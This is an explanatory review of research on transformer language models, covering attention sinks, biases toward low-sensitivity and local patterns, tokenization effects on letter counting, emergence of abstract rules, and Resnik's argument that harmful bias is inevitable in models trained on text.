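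Ran-Milo's proof starts by assuming that a model solves the task without such a sink. At some position where the output should be zero, the model then gives substantial weight to an ordinary token. To keep the output near zero, it has to map that token's value close to zero. But the same value is part of the average that the model must output at the trigger. Ran-Milo shows that the model would have to erase the values of two tokens that differ substantially. It would then give nearly the same output for both at the trigger, although the correct averages differ, so its error could not be small.

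ReLU attention avoids the conflict. It replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive scores unchanged, and it doesn't require the weights to add up to one. If the scores are −2, −1 and −3, all three weights are zero, and so is the output. Softmax turns the same scores into weights of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. It gave the same weights for scores of 1, 2 and 0 in the example "I wrote a", because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Lowering all the scores therefore cannot switch off a softmax head.

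Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly and gives the start marker no attention. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not, though their accuracy was similar. For softmax models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head had no sink while others did.

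The theorem applies to a simple artificial task, and Ran-Milo expects similar results for related tasks, such as retrieving one particular earlier token. The theorem does not show that attention sinks cause models to miss information in the middle of a prompt.

### Removing sinks after training and before it

Salvatore and colleagues tested what sinks contribute by disrupting attention in layers where the first token received an average weight above 0.8. In the GPT-2 models trained on both recall tasks, the U-shaped recall curve disappeared, but the models also lost much of their accuracy, and not only for the first nouns. Whole-list recall also got worse in the models trained on that task alone, whereas recall of the last few nouns hardly changed. Disrupting attention to other positions affected recall only near those positions, so the wider damage was specific to the first token.

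Removing the early advantage this way flattens the curve by making the model worse. Ran-Milo's theorem suggests this happens because a head that relies on a sink to stay inactive adds unwanted information when the sink is removed. Penalizing attention to the first token during training could have a similar effect, or the model might develop a sink elsewhere.

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, instead changed the design before training. They added a gate after each head's attention calculation, which multiplies the head's output y by numbers between 0 and 1:

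y′ = y · σ(xW), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the vector of the current token and W is a table of trained parameters. A gate value of 0.01 keeps only 1% of that part of the output. A head can therefore stay almost inactive without a sink, even though it still uses softmax. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Models with 1.7 billion parameters had no sink either.

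The causal mask may help explain why an attention sink forms on the first token rather than another, because the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Chowdhury suggests the mask is the true origin of sinks, but the gated models are evidence against this, since they have the same mask and almost no sink.

In the comparison Qiu and colleagues report, models with the gate did no worse than models without it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The larger models were trained on 400 billion tokens and the smaller ones on 3.5 trillion.

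| Model | MMLU, no gate | MMLU, gate | GSM8K, no gate | GSM8K, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters | 58.8% | 60.8% | 52.9% | 55.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 59.1% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 70.2% |

The gate added less than 2% to the running time. It also added parameters to the larger model, but adding at least as many parameters in other ways improved the model less on average. In the smaller model, the researchers narrowed another part of the network to keep the parameter count the same.

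Removing the sink accounts for only some of these gains. When Qiu and colleagues applied the gate to the values instead of the head's output, the first token still received about 30% of the attention, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.03 to 5.82. The gate that removed the sink lowered it to 5.76, so most of the improvement in prediction was possible with a substantial sink. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets the layer represent more complex functions.

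Qiu and colleagues did not report accuracy by position, so it is unclear whether the gate helps models use the middle of a prompt. On RULER, a set of tasks with long prompts, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the longest prompts used in training. The sink therefore did little harm at that length.

The difference was much larger after the researchers adjusted the positional encoding to allow prompts of 128,000 tokens, without training the models further. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The adjustment lowered both models' scores on shorter prompts, but at 32,000 tokens the gated model lost about 7 points while the ordinary one lost about 42. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's sinks depend on the original positional encoding and cannot adapt to the new one without training.

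## What the network finds easy to learn: simple rules, nearby patterns and whole tokens

Many rules usually fit the same training examples, and a network's design affects which one it learns. Transformers tend to learn rules whose output rarely changes when one piece of the input changes. This helps when the true rule is of that kind or when the data contain errors, but it hurts when the answer depends on every digit or letter.

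### Sensitivity

Researchers study this preference with rules that take a string of bits and output yes or no. A rule's sensitivity at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all strings.

The parity of a bit string is whether its number of ones is odd or even. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so parity on three bits has sensitivity 3 at every string.

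The majority function outputs yes if a string has more ones than zeros, and no otherwise. For 110 the output is yes. Changing either one to a zero makes it no, but changing the zero to a one leaves it at yes, so the sensitivity at 110 is 2. The sensitivity is also 2 at the other five strings that contain both ones and zeros, and it is 0 at 000 and 111, where no single change alters the majority. The average over all eight strings is therefore 6 · 2 / 8 = 1.5.

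| Rule on three bits | Sensitivity at 000 | Sensitivity at 110 | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 of 8 |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 of 8 |
| Output the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 8 |

The gap in average sensitivity between parity and majority widens as strings get longer. For 101-bit strings, the average is 101 for parity and only about 8 for majority. In about 84% of these strings, flipping any one bit leaves the majority unchanged.

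### Why transformers rarely learn parity

Transformers learn majority reliably but usually fail to learn parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a transformer with one layer cannot represent parity. The average sensitivity of any rule it computes can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the string's length, while the average sensitivity of parity equals the length. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer, with softmax attention and a causal mask, that computes parity at any length. For deeper networks, the difficulty therefore seems to be finding the right parameters.

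Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore studied how much of the space of possible parameters different rules take up. Their main theorem concerns a network with random parameters, L layers and vectors of D numbers. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large N, the number of N-bit strings with sensitivity 0 is at least

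N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

With vectors of 65 numbers and four layers, the exponent is 3. If 1,000 bits are enough for the theorem to apply, the network has at least a billion such strings. That is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, but parity has none, so a random network almost surely does not compute parity on long inputs. The theorem does not rule out majority, which has far more of these strings than the minimum.

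The proof starts with a single string of N bits. The last position receives an average over all the bits, so changing one bit changes that average by an amount proportional to 1/N. Layer normalization divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so it can greatly magnify this small change if the standard deviation is close to zero.

A network needs this magnification to answer parity questions on long strings with a fixed margin of confidence. Kövér and colleagues show that very few parameter settings bring the standard deviation close enough to zero to produce it, so in most networks changing one bit of the string hardly affects the output. They also show that the probabilities of exceptions, added up over all lengths, have a finite total. By a standard theorem of probability, exceptions therefore occur at only finitely many lengths.

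Kozachinskiy and colleagues' construction is compatible with this result because it only has to make the right answer more probable than the others, with no minimum margin.

Random transformers lean towards low sensitivity compared with rules chosen at random. Kövér and colleagues made this comparison using a rule that assigns yes or no to each string by a coin toss. On long strings, such a rule has at least one string with sensitivity 0 about 63% of the time, but on average it has only one. Experiments on strings of 100 bits suggest that the tendency in random transformers is even stronger than the theorem requires, since the sensitivity was 0 or close to it at the vast majority of strings.

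### A rule that theory excludes and networks learn

The theorem also excludes the rule that outputs the first bit, because that rule has sensitivity 1 on every input. But every transformer Kövér and colleagues trained on this rule learned it perfectly on 100-bit strings.

Both can be true because softmax spreads attention more thinly over longer inputs. Suppose a network gives the first token an attention score 10 higher than every other token's. Among 100 tokens, the first gets 99.6% of the attention. Among a million, it gets about 2%, because the other tokens' small weights add up. Parameters that work well on 100 tokens can therefore fail on a million. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may apply only to inputs longer than those used in practice.

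Networks trained on parity with 100-bit inputs did not learn the rule. The theorem does not distinguish parity from the first-bit rule, so it does not explain why one was hard to learn and the other easy. Average sensitivity, which is 100 for parity and 1 for the first-bit rule, fits this difference better.

The theorem is also about random parameters, whereas training changes parameters systematically. Kövér and colleagues call the excluded rules "provably unlearnable", but they connect random networks to trained ones partly through an analogy with Bayesian inference, which they admit is inexact.

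Writing out steps makes parity much easier in principle. A model can write down the parity so far after each bit, so each step only has to combine that result with the next bit. This step has a sensitivity of 2 however long the string is, although the model must still keep its place in the string.

### When the training inputs contain errors

A preference for simple rules matters most when the training data contain mistakes. Peters, Deng and colleagues (*Trapped by Simplicity*, 2026) labeled random strings of bits according to a true rule, then flipped each bit with a fixed probability. They trained models on the corrupted strings with the original labels and tested whether the models had learned the true rule, which gives the correct labels for clean strings.

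The best rule for corrupted strings can be simpler than the true one. Suppose the true rule outputs yes only for 111, and each bit has a 30% chance of being wrong. When a model receives 111, the probability that the original string was also 111 is only 0.7³, or about 34%, so "no" is the better guess, as it is for every other string. A model that always outputs no is right on 87.5% of corrupted strings, while one that uses the true rule is right on only 83.6%. On clean strings, the true rule is always right, while always outputting no is still right only 87.5% of the time.

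Some rules do not have this problem. If each bit is wrong with probability p, the parity of k bits is still correct with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ) / 2

If each of four bits is flipped independently with probability p = 10%, their parity stays the same about 70% of the time. This chance is above 50% whenever p is below 50%, so the parity of the corrupted string is the best guess of the original parity. The same holds for majority when the number of relevant bits is odd. A model that minimizes errors on corrupted strings can then learn the true rule.

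Transformers did well in these cases. Peters and colleagues compared them with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with a weaker preference for simple rules. In three tasks, the answer was the majority of three or five relevant bits among 20 to 50. At each error rate, the researchers trained 300 networks of each kind, with different settings and random starts. At modest error rates, the median transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits among 20 more often than LSTMs did, although many transformers failed. LSTMs almost never learned it from corrupted strings.

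Low sensitivity also helps when a trained model receives corrupted input. If each input bit is wrong with probability p, the probability that a rule's output changes is at most p times the rule's average sensitivity. With p = 10% and an average sensitivity of 0.5, input errors change at most 5% of the outputs.

Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random rules, each depending on a few of ten bits, and trained a transformer to learn each rule from corrupted strings. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new corrupted strings but usually failed on clean ones. They succeeded on clean strings only when the best rule for corrupted strings was about as accurate and as sensitive as the true rule. That best rule was never more sensitive than the true one.

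A calculation for random rules on many bits shows how much simpler the best rule becomes. The average sensitivity of a random rule on n bits is n/2. For the best rule on corrupted strings, it is about

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

This is about 0.43n when 10% of the bits are wrong and 0.24n when 30% are.

A preference for simple rules did not necessarily cause these failures. If the simpler rule makes fewer errors on the training distribution, any method that minimizes those errors should learn that rule.

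### Rewarding sensitive rules

To isolate the preference for simple rules, Peters and colleagues looked for a true rule that is almost as accurate on corrupted strings as a much simpler one. They chose a rule that outputs yes if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones. In the corrupted strings, each bit has a 20% chance of being flipped.

The best rule for corrupted strings also outputs yes when two of the bits are ones. It is right on about 62.4% of corrupted strings, compared with 62.0% for the true rule. It is also simpler, with an average sensitivity of about 2.6 instead of 3.5, but it is right on only 89% of clean strings. Transformers moved towards this simpler rule during training. LSTMs also failed, but they did so by memorizing the training examples.

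The researchers then added a term to the loss that favors sensitive rules:

new loss = ordinary loss − λ · (average sensitivity of the model's rule)

With λ = 1, transformers could learn the true rule. In this case, counteracting the bias improved generalization to clean strings.

The remedy worked only for a narrow range of λ. A developer without clean data would have trouble finding that range, because the two rules are almost equally accurate on corrupted strings.

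It also failed on a second task, in which the true rule outputs yes if at least two of four relevant bits are ones. Each bit has a 32% chance of being wrong. On these corrupted strings, the best rule outputs yes if at least one of the four bits is a one, and it is about two percentage points more accurate than the true rule. No model came close to the true rule at any value of λ tried.

Peters and colleagues used the added term only on these two rules and did not test whether it would harm transformers on tasks where low sensitivity helps, such as finding the majority of five bits. The LSTMs' tendency to memorize suggests that it might, though LSTMs differ from transformers in many other ways.

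The effect also required a lot of noise. When less than about 10% of the bits were wrong, the best rule for the corrupted strings was usually the true one. The errors were independent of one another, unlike many mistakes in real text. Occasional misprints in training text therefore may not have the same effect.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) describes a similar trade-off when the labels contain the errors. The study compared transformers with plain MLPs, which have no attention, on parities that depended on about half of the input bits. Transformers were less affected by wrong labels but had difficulty with parities of many bits, even with a large training set. The MLPs were more prone to overfitting but improved steadily with more data.

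More data could even make the transformers less accurate. In one comparison, accuracy fell when Paren doubled the network's width, used 30 times as many examples and trained for twice as many steps. With so many different examples, the transformer was still learning slowly when training ended. Architecture may explain only part of the difference between the transformers and the MLPs, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as MLPs of the same nominal size, and only the transformers used two common methods of preventing overfitting.

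### Patterns between neighbors

Networks also learn a language more easily if the last few symbols are enough to predict the next one. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) measure this with m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m − 1 symbols before it.

A long string can be built by repeatedly choosing a or b at random and writing each choice twice, as in "aabbbbaa". For a reader who sees only the previous letter and does not know where the pairs begin, the next letter matches it 75% of the time, so the 2-local entropy is 0.81 bits. Moving the first letter of every pair to the first half of the string and the second letter to the second half gives "abbaabba". The reordering is reversible, so the string as a whole is as predictable as before. But the previous letter no longer helps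 predict the next one, and the 2-local entropy rises to 1 bit.

Someya and colleagues reordered an English text collection in similar ways. They reversed each string, separated the odd and even positions, or shuffled the symbols according to a fixed pattern. They then trained transformers and LSTMs on each version. The higher a version's m-local entropy, the worse the models learned it, even though every version had the same total uncertainty. They found the same trend in artificial languages produced by randomly generated automata, which rules out a peculiarity of English as the cause.

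LSTMs showed the same preference, so it does not depend on attention. It may not come from architecture at all, because both kinds of network learned by predicting the next symbol and the researchers did not vary that objective.

A preference for nearby patterns suits ordinary language, because words that are informative about each other tend to appear close together. Linguists attribute this to the limits of human memory. But the preference puts a model at a disadvantage when the clue to the next word is far away.

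### What remains of the random start

Networks have some biases before training. As described earlier, its MLPs make an untrained GPT-2 predict a few arbitrary tokens far more often than chance. Li and colleagues trace the effect to the activation function, which each MLP applies to every number it computes.

Two random vectors are on average at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. A function such as ReLU replaces their negative entries with zero, so the entries can no longer cancel out and the vectors point partly in the same direction. Li and colleagues prove that the average similarity is 1/π, or about 0.32, after one simplified ReLU layer and approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. With tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the average similarity stays at 0.

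Attention strengthens the effect by averaging tokens, which preserves the direction they share and cancels out much of the rest. In a simplified two-step network, the similarity was 0.31 after the first MLP. A second MLP raised it to 0.49, while averaging 128 tokens raised it to 0.98. Different prompts therefore produce similar final vectors, which give the same token the highest score.

Only a trace of this preference remains after training. Li and colleagues trained a network on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared its last hidden layer before and after training. The correlations were weak but consistently higher than those with a network that had a different random start. In a test with four random starts, a statistical method matched each trained network to its own starting point, even though all four had seen the same text in the same order.

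This could help people identify which model another was derived from, but it does not show that a trained chatbot favors particular words because of its random initialization. Li and colleagues examined the hidden layer because training acts most directly on the token predictions.

### Whole tokens and letter counting

Before text reaches the network, a tokenizer converts it into numbered tokens, and the numbers don't indicate how the tokens are spelled. A model therefore has to learn spelling from its training text, for instance from passages that spell words out.

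Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, although the right answer is 1. The word can be split into four tokens: "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". To answer directly, the model has to recall how many Ds each token contains (1, 0, 0 and 0) and add up the numbers, whereas a person who sees the letters can just count them.

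The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved the letter-counting problem by first spelling out the word one letter at a time, which turns the letters into separate tokens that the model can count. A model that can run code can also use a program to count the letters. Current models with either ability can therefore work around the problem without changes to the network or tokenizer, but the spelling is still hidden in the tokens when a model answers immediately.

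Tokenization does not explain every counting error. For example, it does not obviously explain why GPT-4 counted 30 letters much more accurately than 29.

### Abstract rules from varied data

Some researchers have thought that certain features of transformers make it easier to learn abstract rules, which apply whatever the words are. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested this by training small networks from scratch.

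Each prompt gave one complete example of a pattern and the start of a second example. If the pattern is ABA, as in "cat dog cat, sun moon", the right continuation is "sun", and if it is ABB, as in "cat dog dog, sun moon", the right continuation is "moon". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens, and the networks had to continue the pattern with tokens in new combinations.

A network could solve this task by learning which tokens usually play which role, much as models learn to rely on sentence templates. Or it could represent the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them, which Li and Webb call a symbolic mechanism.

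To find out which it did, they recorded the network's average internal state at the third token, once for ABA prompts and once for ABB prompts. They then ran the network on a new ABA prompt and, without changing any words, subtracted the ABA average from its internal state and added the ABB average. If the network represents the roles abstractly, its output should now follow the ABB pattern. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which this happens.

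Varied training data raised the flip rate sharply:

| What varied in the training data | Less varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always play the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

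Networks with a low flip rate could still do well on familiar kinds of prompts. For example, networks trained on only 100 tokens, each always playing the same role, answered ordinary test prompts correctly. These networks failed when Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles, but networks with a larger vocabulary passed.

The mechanism sometimes developed even when variety was low. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, networks first learned a solution based on simple statistics. The flip rate rose sharply when Li and Webb continued training long after accuracy had levelled off.

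Changing the architecture made much less difference. Using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, Li and Webb removed three features of transformers one at a time. The version with separate MLP weights for each position and the version that used the same vector as query, key and value both reached a flip rate of 100%, like the ordinary transformer. A third version, which computed attention scores with a small network instead of multiplying queries and keys, reached about 90%. A plain MLP with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

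A second task gave similar results. The networks read two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", and had to give the word paired with one of the names. Transformers and MLPs both reached a flip rate of 100% with varied data, but the transformers' rate fell to 44% when each token always played the same role.

On these tasks, the transformer's special features affected how fast the networks learned more than what they learned. It is less certain that the same is true of large language models. Earlier research found three kinds of attention head that handle abstract rules in these models. Li and Webb's transformers developed only the first kind, which infers the rule from the example, and they applied the rule to new tokens in a different way. The plain MLP could also take in only 16 tokens, so its success does not show that a network without attention could follow abstract rules through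 a long prompt.

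## Whether a model of text can tell acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones

Language models can learn rules that apply regardless of the specific words, but Resnik argues that they can't learn from text alone which of their generalizations people should not act on. He concludes that harmful bias is inevitable in large language models as currently designed. The argument first circulated as a draft in June 2024, and the journal *Computational Linguistics* published it in 2025.

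### Three facts about nurses

The purpose of a language model is to match the probabilities of real text as closely as possible. Resnik thinks current models could hardly do this as well as they do without capturing much of what leads people to write as they do. That includes grammar and everyday physics, but also stereotypes, extreme nationalism and misinformation that people treat as fact.

The next step is that nothing in the statistics of text separates the useful part from the harmful part. Resnik illustrates this with three statements, all of them true in the United States today:

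- A nurse is a healthcare worker.
- A nurse is likely to wear blue at work.
- A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion.

Working in healthcare is part of the meaning of "nurse", but what nurses wear is contingent. It could change without changing what the word means. Using the color of someone's work clothes to guess whether they are a nurse is harmless. But Resnik considers it wrong for a party guest to treat women in dresses as more likely to be nurses than men in suits, even when the statistics support the guess.

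In text, all three facts are patterns in which words appear together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of passages about a nurse's uniform call it blue, and 90% of passages about a nurse at a gala mention a dress. A model that ignores either pattern and treats two options as equally likely has an average loss of 0.69 nats on that word. Learning either pattern lowers the loss by 0.37 nats, and so would learning an equally strong pattern that follows from the meaning of "nurse".

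Models also learn indirect connections. Resnik's example is the novel *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which rarely appear together but both appear with "outnumbered". Deleting every sentence that links "nurse" with "she" could therefore leave the two words connected through others, such as "gentle". Resnik concludes that later training, including training on human preferences, cannot reliably remove the harmful patterns while keeping the rest.

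Resnik applies the argument to any future model that learns to predict large amounts of text containing human biases. The argument does not depend on attention, the causal mask or any other feature of transformers.

### Measuring the use of unacceptable information

Resnik's general measure of bias compares a system's output with the output it would give if it ignored the input. For harmful bias, Resnik compares the output with what the system would produce if it lacked only the information it should not use:

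B_h = 1 / D( P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)) )

Here r_f(a) is the system's representation of the input a, and r_n(a) is the same representation without the unacceptable information. D is again the KL divergence.

As written, the formula gives a higher score for harmful bias to a program that depends less on unacceptable information. Suppose a program gives a job application an 80% chance of an interview, but only 50% when it has no information about gender. The divergence is 0.28 bits, so B_h, its inverse, is 3.6. If removing gender lowers the chance only from 52% to 50% in a second program, the divergence is about 0.0012 bits and B_h is about 870. The divergence without the inverse does what Resnik describes, since it grows as the output depends more on unacceptable information.

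People have to decide what to leave out of r_n(a), and the answer varies with the task. A doctor may need to know a patient's sex to choose a treatment, while an employer should usually ignore it. Norms also change, and Resnik notes that glasses carried a stigma in the 1930s that is hard to imagine today. Resnik wants developers to explain such choices openly, instead of leaving them to small groups of technologists with informal ideas of harm.

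Information is difficult to remove even after people agree to exclude it. An applicant's first name, sports and college can still reveal gender after someone has deleted every "she" from the application.

### When the statistic is accurate

In a comment on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 Language Log post about the draft, Philip Taylor objected to the party example. Taylor asked how an assumption about what is likely can be inappropriate if the statistics support it, and cited British figures, according to which 91% of nurses and midwives are women and male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one.

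At a party of 100 nurses and 100 surgeons, suppose nine of the nurses are men and eleven of the surgeons are women. Someone who guessed that every woman was a nurse and every man a surgeon would be right about 180 people, or 90% of the guests, but would always be wrong about the male nurses and female surgeons.

Resnik replied in the comments that claims about likelihood are subtler than claims about what is true of a person, but can still be unacceptable. Resnik gave the example of a bank that denies someone a loan solely because members of their group, G, default more often. The bank uses P(default | G), which considers only group membership, when it could use P(default | G, A, B, C), which also considers the applicant's other characteristics, A, B and C.

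This explains only part of the difference, and Resnik described the reply as unfinished. Someone who guesses from blue clothes that a person is a nurse also ignores that person's other characteristics, yet Resnik accepts that guess. A bank that combined group membership with income and savings would be considering the applicant's other characteristics, but it could still treat the applicant unfairly. Group membership is off limits because of a moral or legal rule about using it, and the frequencies alone do not contain that rule.

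### What the same loss can teach

A model trained on text might learn which patterns are acceptable, because people write about what is acceptable. Training text contains dictionaries, complaints about sexism, court rulings, and stories in which someone mistakes a surgeon for a nurse and apologizes.

Suppose a model is predicting the next words of "It is sexist to assume that a nurse is a". If it could not tell the stereotype that nurses are women from the fact that they are healthcare workers, it might give "woman" and "healthcare worker" a probability of 50% each. Its loss would then be 0.69 nats if the text continues with "woman", compared with only 0.05 nats for a model that gives "woman" 95%. The same objective that rewards a model for learning the stereotype can therefore also reward it for recognizing that it is a stereotype.

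Resnik grants that a model can describe the difference between acceptable and unacceptable patterns, and may even respond without bias when a prompt directly asks it to. The dispute is about whether the model also applies this distinction when the prompt doesn't ask. A model could complete the sentence about sexism correctly and still make every nurse in its stories a woman, and research on covert stereotypes has found similar inconsistencies.

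*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) argues that the probabilities an ideal model assigns to text would be enough to work out which sentences entail which. "She is a nurse" entails that she is a healthcare worker, but not that she wears blue or owns a dress. Entailment could therefore separate the definition of "nurse" from contingent facts about nurses, at least in an ideal model, but it would not separate the harmless fact about blue clothes from the one about dresses.

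*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes both meaning and norms in terms of probable continuations. On this view, "2+1=" and "1+2=" have the same meaning because the same answers can follow them. The norm for a prompt is a summary, such as the average, of the texts a model might write next. This is close to the view Resnik opposes, and it uses "norm" in a different sense from Resnik's. If most of a model's stories about nurses feature women, women are the norm in this statistical sense, whether or not the pattern is acceptable.

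### Evidence from inside the models

A model's answers are weak evidence in this dispute, so researchers need to look at its internal representations. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is This Just Fantasy?* for a related distinction, between events that are unusual and events that cannot happen. Their sentences describe four kinds of event: chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because the last phrase breaks a requirement of the words themselves.

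For each pair of categories, the researchers ran matched sentences through a model and recorded its internal vector at the final period. They averaged the differences between the matched vectors to get a direction from one category towards the other. They then tested this direction by checking which of two new sentences lay further along it.

In models with at least two billion parameters, this method separated the categories at least as well as comparing sentence probabilities did. It also worked on sentences from other datasets, including pairs that use the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Smaller models did worse, and for some distinctions comparing sentence probabilities worked better.

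The probabilities a model assigns to text also contain some of this information. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that models on average assign the highest probability to descriptions of probable events, with progressively lower probabilities for improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones.

In copies of OLMo 2 7B saved during training, the direction that sets inconceivable events apart emerged early, and the one that separates improbable from impossible events emerged last. Learning to predict text can therefore produce an internal distinction between what rarely happens and what the meanings of words rule out. This weakens Resnik's claim that models have no basis for separating meaning from contingent fact, although the test sentences covered only a few kinds of semantic error and no definitions.

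The study does not address the harder part of the nurse example, because none of its four categories is moral. A comparable test for acceptability would need pairs of generalizations that are equally accurate and equally common, with only one in each pair acceptable to use. It would also have to show that changing the internal direction changes the model's decisions. Lepori and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that their directions affect what a model writes.

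### Samples that lean towards an ideal

Other experiments show that something like a value judgment influences what models produce. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) made up a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 a list of how many hours each of 100 people spent glubbing, averaging about 45, and a grade for each person from A+ to D−. They asked the model to pick a sample number of hours, and repeated this 100 times for each way of grading.

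| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of the samples it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Close to the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly each time, but its samples shifted towards the hours with good grades. With random grades or no grades, the samples did not differ significantly from the list. The shift persisted despite instructions meant to remove it.

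GPT-4 may have treated the grades as a hint about which number the user wanted, since they had no other purpose in the prompt. This explanation fits the researchers' tests of existing concepts less well. They asked 15 models for the average, the ideal and a sample for 500 concepts, such as hours of television per day, without supplying grades. The samples fell on the ideal side of the average more often than chance would predict. When GPT-4 played the role of a doctor, it tended to recommend shorter recovery times than the average it had given, which could put patients at risk.

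These results count against the idea that models reproduce only frequencies. But a model that leans towards an ideal is not necessarily fairer, because its ideals may differ from people's. In an earlier version of the study, Sivaprasad and colleagues compared a model with human volunteers on 40 concepts. How far the model's samples leaned towards its ideals did not correlate (−0.02) with how far the volunteers' samples leaned towards theirs. The model gave zero as the ideal for 19 concepts, while the volunteers did so for only one. For the share of high school students who drink, for example, the volunteers' average ideal was 13.7%.

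It is also unclear whether next-token prediction causes the lean. Sivaprasad and colleagues report that the lean increases with model size and with post-training on instructions and human preferences, but they do not establish its origin.

Post-training can also leave a model unable to sample from a distribution it can describe. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options with equal probability. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the favored option scored over 14 nats higher than its rival, which makes it more than a million times as probable. This bias might distort GPT-4's samples in the glubbing experiment, but a preference for one fixed number would not make the samples rise and fall with the grades.

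This is a clear case of the gap Resnik describes between stating something and acting on it. However, the paper attributes the failure to instruction tuning rather than to the pretraining objective, which Resnik blames.

### Who has to prove what

Resnik concedes that the paper does not prove that pretrained models fail to encode the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable patterns. He asks critics for a convincing counterargument or for evidence beyond a model's direct answers. He also suggests that a 2023 proof about hallucination might lead to a formal result on harmful bias.

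Published replies have so far added little. Stephen Downes, in a short blog post, doubts that models cannot separate definitions from statistical generalizations, but gives no argument. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias while a model generates text, cites the inevitability claim and asks what would follow if it were true.

Resnik also doubts that better benchmark scores could settle the question, because a bias may survive in a form that no test covers. He draws a comparison with doctors who know that a new cancer treatment works through the immune system, and therefore which side effects to look for. Nobody understands language models well enough to know where to look for remaining biases. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence than test scores, though this makes Resnik's claim difficult to refute. Experiments that change a model's internal representation and measure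 the effect on its decisions would come closest to providing that evidence.

Some objections concern whether the problem matters in practice. Resnik looked for systematic studies of harm to real users and found hardly any, because most research demonstrates bias in artificial tests. Resnik argues that signs of possible harm are enough to delay a new drug and should prompt similar caution with language models. Resnik also responds to the objection that people are biased too, arguing that developers can change a model's design and that people have much less experience with models' biases than with human ones.

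The argument also assumes a general-purpose model that learns from a huge, mostly unselected sample of human text, with no images or other evidence about the world. Resnik accepts that the conclusion could change if these conditions do, and they have partly changed already. Developers now select much of their training text and add trillions of synthetic tokens, and some models also learn from images. These changes don't guarantee less bias, since a model that writes synthetic text can pass on its own stereotypes.

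### A separate place for word meaning

Resnik proposes starting by designing systems that distinguish a word's standing meaning, which is stable over long periods, from what the word conveys in a particular context. The standing meaning of "nurse" would include healthcare but not gender.

Researchers already use this distinction to detect bias. Resnik cites a 2022 study by Dallas Card and colleagues, who measured how often texts about immigrants associate groups such as Mexicans with vermin or disease. The standing meaning of "Mexican" includes being human, so these associations must come from the context. If a model represented standing meaning separately from information that comes from context, people could write rules such as "hiring decisions must not rely on gender" and check whether its internal workings followed them.

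The separation would not identify harmful bias by itself, because whether a fact is part of a word's meaning is a separate question from whether it is acceptable to use. The table adds a case that Resnik's three statements do not cover.

| | Usually acceptable to use | Often unacceptable to use |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the word's meaning | A nurse is a healthcare worker | A widow has been married (when an employer is hiring) |
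| Contingent fact | A nurse is likely to wear blue at work | A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion |

A system that relied only on standing meaning would lose the harmless fact about blue clothes along with the one about dresses, and it could still use a widow's marital history against her. People would therefore still have to specify which uses are unacceptable. The separation might make such rules easier to enforce if the model does not recover the excluded information indirectly.

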